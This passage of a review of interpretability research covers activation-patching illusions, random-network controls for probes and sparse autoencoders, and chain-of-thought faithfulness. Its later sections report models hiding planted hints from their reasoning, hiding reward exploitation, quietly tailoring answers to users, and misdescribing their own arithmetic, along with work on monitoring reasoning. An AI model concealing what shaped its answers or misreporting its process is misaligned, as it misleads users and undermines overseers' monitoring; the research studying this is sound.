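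The network now behaves as if its input were 5, so the patch appears fully successful. The researcher would conclude that this direction encodes the input, but the patch worked by activating a unit that is never active in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They looked for information about which name came first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. They searched the neurons of a layer that had seemed unimportant in Wang and colleagues' circuit. At least three-quarters of the dimensions of these neurons' activation space have no effect on anything later in the model, so the space contains many disconnected directions.

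| What the researchers patched | Share of the margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction inside it cut the margin by nearly half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, though it should have made no difference if the direction carried the signal. A direction trained on the residual stream did much better, cutting the margin by 140.7% before this check and 127.5% after.

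### The published rebuttal

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these cases reflect how networks spread information over many neurons.

They read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and the same method flipped about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, so a part that shifts half of the margin matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

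Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair of facts, so it could simply force the answer it was trained on. They want researchers to train each direction on many examples and test it on others. This criticism is fair for the experiment on facts, but it doesn't explain the results in the table above.

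Their most technical objection is that the check would reject even *h*₃. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that the output ignores and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5. But it falls short only because they leave the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output. So the example gives little evidence about whether the check works in a real model.

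The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The original paper concedes that in the tiny network, a different choice of axes would make the "illusory" direction the real one. But it argues that in a real model, such a change would have to mix separate components, such as a layer's neurons and the residual stream.

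### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, approach the dispute by asking how a part can do more than the whole. They use the effect of patching the entire activation as a reference, because it involves no training and copies only what the network itself computed. For small changes, they prove that:

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

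A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 table, the rest would have to contribute about −8 − 46.7 = −54.7%, though this estimate is rough because the changes aren't small.

In one study, researchers trained directions on 90 tasks in fourteen models. Just before the output, intervening on a direction found by the standard version of distributed alignment search had a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation on almost all tasks. In one small model reading film reviews, the effect was three times as large. When the researchers changed only the training goal, so that it aimed to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore partly a result of the training.

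By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues count as a success has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the full residual stream. But a direction can be wrong even if its effect doesn't exceed that of the full component. In the tiny network, copying all three hidden units gives 5, the same result as copying along the misleading direction.

### When the mapping does the work

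Distributed alignment search assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study what happens without that assumption. They use a rule called an alignment map to convert an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. They swap those numbers between runs, convert the result back and let the network finish its computation.

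They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, with a perfect interchange score. The proof needs some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
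- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Under these conditions, the map can act as a lookup table. It can identify which inputs the activations came from and supply an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the task with two names, flexible maps scored 100% even on language models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, they scored over 80% on random networks. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training.

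The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. One proposed algorithm for the equality task still scored about 50%, even with a flexible map. The maps for the names task also scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names outside their training data.

### Unstated assumptions

The conclusion a researcher can draw from an intervention therefore depends on assumptions about the network and the test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers with causal claims to list them. For activation patching, they name three:

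- The chosen parts include every route by which the input affects the behaviour.
- The patch does not open a dormant route.
- The output measure reflects the property under study.

They also want each paper to test at least one assumption and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

They checked ten well-known papers and found no section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. Eight relied, wholly or partly, on a test score to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score would single out that mechanism. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were about how such tests fail.

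Two people then coded a further 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any. However, they worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would almost certainly have missed one in the main text. They also agreed on only 57% of the papers when rating how far each disclosed the assumptions.

The audit of ten papers is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. A missing section also doesn't mean that researchers ignored the issue. For example, Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit covers every causal route, but Wang and colleagues had addressed that question with their completeness tests.

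### Error bounds on intervention scores

Researchers often report an intervention score as a single number with no margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides one. The simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, is:

margin of error = √(ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests and *δ* is the accepted chance that the true average lies outside the margin. With 1,000 tests and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is about ±0.043. This margin is valid only if the researcher fixes *n* in advance. But people watch the results come in and may stop testing once they look good, so Asiaee also gives bounds that remain valid however often someone checks.

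Researchers using the method must specify which interventions the average covers, and that choice can decide the result. Asiaee simplified an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the values of some kept units between images and checked whether the full and simplified networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, the figure was 68.9%. Both figures are correct, so a claim that the simplified network is "99% faithful" means little without a description of the swaps used.

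Asiaee tested five GPT-2 circuits for the names task, with between 3 and 13 attention heads. After a corrupted prompt disrupted the model's answer, restoring any one of the circuits brought back between 95.9% and 97.2% of the margin, give or take about half a percentage point. These error bounds let a researcher be confident that all five circuits score above 95%, but they don't show which one the model uses, if any. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score but doesn't identify the mechanism.

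### Ways to rule out rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations may pass the same intervention test. Sometimes the evidence isn't enough to choose between them, and researchers need to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

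The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to limit the class of mappings, but they know of no principled way to choose the limit. They suggest straight-line maps when researchers have reason to believe that the model stores the variable that way. This restriction would not have prevented the other problems, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction is a straight line and Méloux and colleagues matched variables to plain groups of neurons.

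Testing on new inputs is easy and exposes maps that have memorised their training data, as the experiment with unfamiliar names showed. It would not expose the misleading direction in the tiny network, because intervening on that direction gives the expected output for every pair of inputs. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there is hardly anything new to test.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't show which one is right either. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. The same preference would also have favoured the worse of Wang and colleagues' two circuits.

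The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues think that much of the dispute between Makelov and Wu stems from different goals, since a direction that reliably changes the output is useful for prediction and control whatever path its effect takes through the model. Accepting several explanations is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer the model, but risky for someone who removes the circuit behind a dangerous ability and assumes the ability is gone, because a second mechanism may still produce it.

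These results cast doubt on the claim that a particular circuit is how the model does the task, but not on every claim that rests on an intervention. The narrower claim that the swap made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" holds whichever full account of the model is correct. The results also give no reason to prefer neuron labels or text explanations, which usually face fewer tests and leave at least as many rival explanations open.

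### What would settle the dispute

The most informative experiment would use a network whose builders know its mechanism but whose explainers do not. The network should perform many tasks, so that it resembles a language model more than the XOR network does. Researchers would collect every account that passes the usual tests, find interventions for which the accounts predict different outputs, and record the predictions before running them. If only the true account passed, the large number of passing accounts found so far would be due to tests that were too easy. If incompatible accounts passed every intervention test that anyone could devise, proponents of the circuits-first view would have to give up the claim that passing such tests reveals the mechanism.

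Researchers don't know the correct explanation for a behaviour in an ordinary language model, but they can still use intervention tests to compare two rival circuits. If both circuits pass, researchers can switch off each one alone and then both together. If the behaviour continues when either circuit is off but stops when both are, the model probably has two mechanisms that can produce it, in which case neither circuit is the whole explanation.

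## Whether a method would explain a random network just as well

Most of the rival explanations so far were for networks that had learned a task, but some methods also produce explanations for systems that have learned nothing. The best-known example comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Their analysis still found signs of activity in the salmon's brain cavity.

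The scanner divides its image into small blocks called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 of them for a change in signal while the photographs were showing, and 16 passed a threshold of 0.001. Their error was to run thousands of tests with a threshold meant for one. At that threshold, noise alone passes one test in 1,000, so about eight voxels should pass by chance. Sixteen is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise and tend to pass together.

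Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with learned features. Suppose they test 10,000 features for a link with deception, and none of them is linked to it. At a significance threshold of 0.001, they should still expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

Researchers commonly correct for this in two ways. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher who accepts a 5% chance of any false discovery would use 0.05 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000005. This can miss weak but real effects. The second method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. If 30 features pass at 0.001 and about 10 would pass by chance, a third of the discoveries may be false. The researcher then tightens the threshold until that share is acceptable. When Bennett and colleagues applied both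 kinds of correction to the salmon data, no voxels passed, even when they relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 paper by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, describes a test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive. Several correlations passed a significance threshold of 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those, but a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This was not luck, because even a random network gives each word its own list of numbers. A probe can learn which lists tend to appear in negative reviews, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

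### Random labels for probes

Researchers who used probes noticed a version of this problem early. A probe that identifies nouns with 97% accuracy may be reading grammar from the activations, or it may have learned for itself which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task to tell these apart. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 grammatical labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a verb. They reasoned that a probe could do this only by memorising a label for each word. They then calculated:

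selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

For ELMo, an early language model, the results included these:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the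 word easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a probe's success on random labels always comes from the probe itself. Its probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although a different test had suggested it was selective. An activation that identifies a word already contains most of what a probe needs to find that word's label, even a random one.

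Researchers now design control tasks around the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls, by an average of about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

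### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

An SAE has no labels to shuffle, so researchers randomise the model instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a larger language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature. The scores were similar for trained and random models across sizes and layers.

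The researchers also replaced the numbers that represent each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The scores fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. So the labels depend on each word having a consistent representation, which a random network still provides.

The paper gives detailed results for 16 features from the largest trained model and 16 from the same model before training. Their label scores average 0.85 and 0.84, respectively. But the two sets of features differ, as you can see from the averages for earlier and later layers. "Spread" measures how many different words or word fragments activate a feature, and is 0 when only one does.

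| Average over eight features | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Label score, layers 0–12 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Label score, layers 16–28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Spread, layers 0–12 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Spread, layers 16–28 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Eight features are too few to draw conclusions from the smaller differences. The large difference in the last row is consistent with what Heap and colleagues found in their full samples, where features of trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers and features of random models did not.

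In layer 28 of the untrained model, one feature is active on the letters "old", including those in the surname "Bartholdy". Its label says that "old" indicates age, which is wrong for that name, but the label still scores 0.971. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model is active on parts of many different surnames, and its label scores only 0.900. Labels tend to score higher when the feature is easy to describe, and spelling is easier to describe than most things a trained model might represent.

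Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023 on the small model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Many of the resulting features responded to single words such as "file". Others responded to parts of code or mathematical text in ways the researchers couldn't make sense of. People reading the features could therefore see a difference between the trained and random models that mostly didn't show up in Heap and colleagues' average scores.

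### Randomising the tool instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE learned to use them. In another, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. If high scores depend on finding the model's own concepts, these versions should do much worse than normal SAEs. On real activations, they came close:

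| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These SAEs were less random than the comparison may suggest. In the second version, each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. The tests may also distinguish poorly between good and bad SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concluded that two measures in a standard test suite should not be used at their usual settings.

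Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss, because they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They made artificial activations by adding together a few directions at a time from a set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the common directions. The explained variance alone would not have shown a researcher that most of the directions were missing.

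### Circuits in random networks

Circuit methods can fail this control too. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings gave a perfect fit to language models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that exhaustive searches have also found several incompatible explanations for tiny random networks.

The usual faithfulness score can be misleading for a random network, because it divides by the difference between the full model's margin and the margin with every part ablated. Both margins are close to zero in a network that can't do the task. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, a circuit with a margin of 0.05 scores (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01) = 4, or 400%, although all three margins are negligible.

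A random network may also be able to do the task. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas trained only the layers that turn words into numbers and back and left everything in between random. The networks could still perform structured algorithmic tasks. A circuit in such a network could be a correct account of how it gets its answers, even though the circuit's weights are random. Researchers should check whether a random network can do the task before counting a circuit found in it as a false positive.

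### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, in the way that a clinical trial estimates the effect of a drug. They first choose which questions the explanation has to answer, such as what the model will output if a given head is removed. They also choose what kinds of explanation to allow, such as circuits of at most 20 heads, and how to measure a wrong answer. Then:

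error of an explanation = average distance between its answers and the network's answers, over the chosen questions

The choices depend on what the researcher wants to know. Once the researcher has made them, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the smallest error. The paper recommends that researchers report that error, a range of uncertainty, and any other explanations that do equally well.

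Researchers should also name a rival hypothesis about the network and test against it. A comparison with networks whose weights are all random tests whether the architecture and the text are enough to produce the result. Keeping the word representations and randomising the later layers tests whether those representations already contain the information. A comparison with a partly trained copy of the model tests whether the result appears early in training.

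To run the test, the researcher applies the same method to *B* networks built to fit the rival hypothesis and computes:

*p* = (1 + number of those networks that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that the rival would seldom produce such a good score.

### Testing one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that layer 9 of BERT represents whether a film review is positive. The accuracy figures in these steps are invented.

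1. The researcher specifies the measurement, which is how accurately a linear probe on layer 9 classifies reviews it hasn't seen. This can support a claim about what the layer contains, but not that BERT uses the information.
2. The rival hypothesis is that BERT's architecture would allow the same accuracy with random weights.
3. The probe on the real BERT gets 81% of reviews right. The researcher repeats the measurement on resampled reviews and gets a range of 78–84%.
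4. The researcher makes 100 copies of BERT with different random weights and trains a new probe on each, using the same reviews and settings. Seven of these probes score 81% or more.
5. The result is *p* = (1 + 7) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.08. At a threshold of 0.05, the researcher can't rule out the rival, and reports that 81% is well above guessing but not clearly above what a random network allows.

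In the paper, this test used 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. With grammatical labels, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them.

A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict where places are on a map. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers increased it slightly, and the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers. So some claims about trained models still hold when compared with a random network, though most of the information about location was already in the word representations.

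According to the paper, as few as 20 random networks can be enough, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05. But that holds only for a single test. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a *p* of at most 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.004. With 100 random networks, *p* can't go below 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, so no layer could pass, however accurate its probe was. The researcher would need at least 239 random networks for 12 layers and at least 199,999 for 10,000 features. It is more practical to choose a few claims in advance or to test one summary score for the whole set of features.

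### What a random network preserves

A positive result on a random network isn't always an error, because some of the structure in the text survives random processing. Suppose an activation is the sum of two directions, *a* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂, and a random layer multiplies it by a table of numbers *W*. The result is:

*W* × *a* = *f*₁(*W* × *d*₁) + *f*₂(*W* × *d*₂)

The directions have changed, but the strengths *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the same. If only a few directions were active before the random layer, only a few are active after it, and an SAE may be able to find them. Real layers do things that this equation leaves out, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks still seemed to preserve this structure and sometimes strengthen it.

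Whether the SAE's result is wrong then depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher can correctly say that a feature responds to the letters "old" even in an untrained network, but would be wrong to say that the untrained network had learned a concept of age. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about its own grammar result, warning that layers which failed the test may still contain grammatical information that came from the words themselves.

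Similar average scores can also hide features that only the trained model has. Suppose 60 of a trained model's features respond to single words and have labels that score 0.90, while 40 respond to broader concepts and have labels that score 0.775. The average is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.775 = 0.85. A random model with 100 single-word features whose labels all score 0.85 has the same average but none of the broader features. Heap and colleagues found that only trained models had features that responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. They say their result doesn't mean SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

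### What a failed control rules out

If a method scores as well on random networks as on trained ones, the score isn't evidence that researchers have found something the model learned. This is a serious problem for papers that support a new SAE mainly with average label scores. A particular feature may still be meaningful, and other evidence for it may be unaffected. For example, the swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" is still evidence, because a random network has no knowledge of state capitals to redirect. An intervention test is weaker evidence if researchers train a mapping to pass it, as Sutter and colleagues did with their random networks.

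Passing the control shows only that the result depends on training. Two incompatible circuits could both pass, and so could a probe that reads information the model never uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't require these tests in exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. An auditor can therefore follow up a feature label or a line of NLA text without first running the method on a random network. The paper sets a stricter standard for claims that a tool is useful, because a tool can seem to help on a benchmark that has no baseline or margin of error. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, the runs without an NLA provided that baseline.

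## Whether an explanation that sounds right is likely to be right

Most people who read an AI system's explanation have no control test to compare it with, and judge it by whether it makes sense. The explanation may be a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or a self-explanation, which it writes afterwards when asked why it gave that answer. Even researchers often treat the chain of thought as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

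### Planted hints

Researchers can't compare a chain of thought with the model's true reasoning, but they can add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

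Anthropic followed this up in 2025 by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

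Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, the hint counted as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

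The overall rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. Young scored the same answers again by searching for keywords and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
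| It had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags beside the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the middle column that models acknowledge social pressure least often. But the professor hint has the second-lowest rate in that column and the highest in the next column. The rankings probably differ because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 looked for reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint and still present its answer as independent work.

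The rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Both studies nominally tested the same model, so the difference probably doesn't reflect progress. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient, though the company serving the model may also have updated it.

Young's keyword search also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who sees only the answer can easily miss the hint's role. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. The companies behind the leading closed models generally show users a summary of the reasoning, so a user may never see the part that mentions the hint.

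### Preferences that come from a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. An AI agent also reads emails, notes and search results, which can reveal what the user would like to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested both placements on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received material suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. This material appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw data such as browsing history.

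The researchers used a stricter standard than a mention. The chain of thought had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording this:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those say so, then one answer in five follows the preference without recording the decision (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

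All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from the user, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. An instruction to name every source narrowed the gap between tool and user on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because unrecorded tailoring to the user's own message became more common.

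Some of this apparent tailoring may be coincidence, because each question has only two sides and between 43% and 58% of the answers counted took the user's side. To limit this, Gema and colleagues included only cases where the model did not commit to a side when the material was absent. Still, if an answer matched the user's side by chance, the model did not decide to tailor it, so there would be no such decision to record.

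The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to read transcripts and detect tailoring. It scored 0.71–0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Adding the chain of thought to the rest of the transcript improved the score by at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and not detectably when it came from a tool.

### A false account of an addition

A hint test can show that a model's account of its reasoning leaves something out, but researchers need independent evidence about the process to show that the account describes the wrong one. Lindsey and colleagues had such evidence when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to an MIT article quoted by the forum user I Cast Fist, one route adds approximate values and gets about 92, while another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95. When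 asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

That explanation gives a correct way to add the numbers, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal that the model added them differently. This mismatch isn't surprising, because a model learns to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it can learn to add by any computation that predicts the right digits.

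The conclusion depends on the circuit being roughly right, and other circuits may fit the same evidence. But another circuit would support the model's explanation of itself only if that circuit carried out the column method. One sum also isn't enough to tell how often a model's explanation fails to match its computation.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model can add two small numbers, or copy a hinted answer, without writing anything first. On a longer problem, it may need to write down intermediate results to use later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore regards the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative of the model's reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that developers don't need the chain of thought to contain every influence on an answer, only enough information for monitoring.

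METR repeated Anthropic's hint experiments with modifications. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, the reasoning was almost always faithful when the task was complex enough to require it. A detector could also identify with high accuracy whether a hint had been used, even when the reasoning was unfaithful. Emmons and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models, which often followed simple hints without disclosing them but rarely did so with complex ones.

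This is good evidence that the standard tests examine written reasoning under unfavourable conditions. It is more reassuring about a long plan, such as a multi-step cyberattack, than about a slight bias towards what the user wants to hear, which doesn't require the model to write out any steps. It also becomes less reassuring as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, question whether leaving a hint out of a chain of thought shows that the chain is unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models were allowed more tokens for reasoning, they mentioned hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint can also affect the answer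 through the chain of thought without being mentioned, by changing which steps the model writes. The chain is then part of how the model reached its answer, but a reader who sees only the chain still doesn't know that the hint shaped it.

Some studies instead test whether a self-explanation helps predict what the model will do on related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other language models make the predictions. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong ones. At that rate, a predictor that is right 70% of the time without explanations would be right about 80% of the time with them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people, though how much depended on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

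So self-explanations do contain information about how a model behaves. This fits with the hint results, because a model can describe its usual criteria accurately and still leave out the professor's opinion that swayed one answer.

### What readers do with explanations

Most human studies test whether people notice a model's wrong answers, which is different from noticing false accounts of how the model reached them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Most participants couldn't solve the problems alone but knew enough to follow an explanation. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

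| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Chains of thought did better than that in their results, raising acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and leaving acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and two-sided arguments lowered it by seven, but both changes could easily be chance.

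In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But a different model had written the argument after the AI had answered, so it played no part in producing the answer. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

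In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations designed to mislead. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating on the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The most persuasive styles combined a neutral tone with citations, statistics or formal proofs.

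The study shows that people who relied on well-written explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Everyone saw an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better without one. The researchers also removed the least convincing explanations beforehand.

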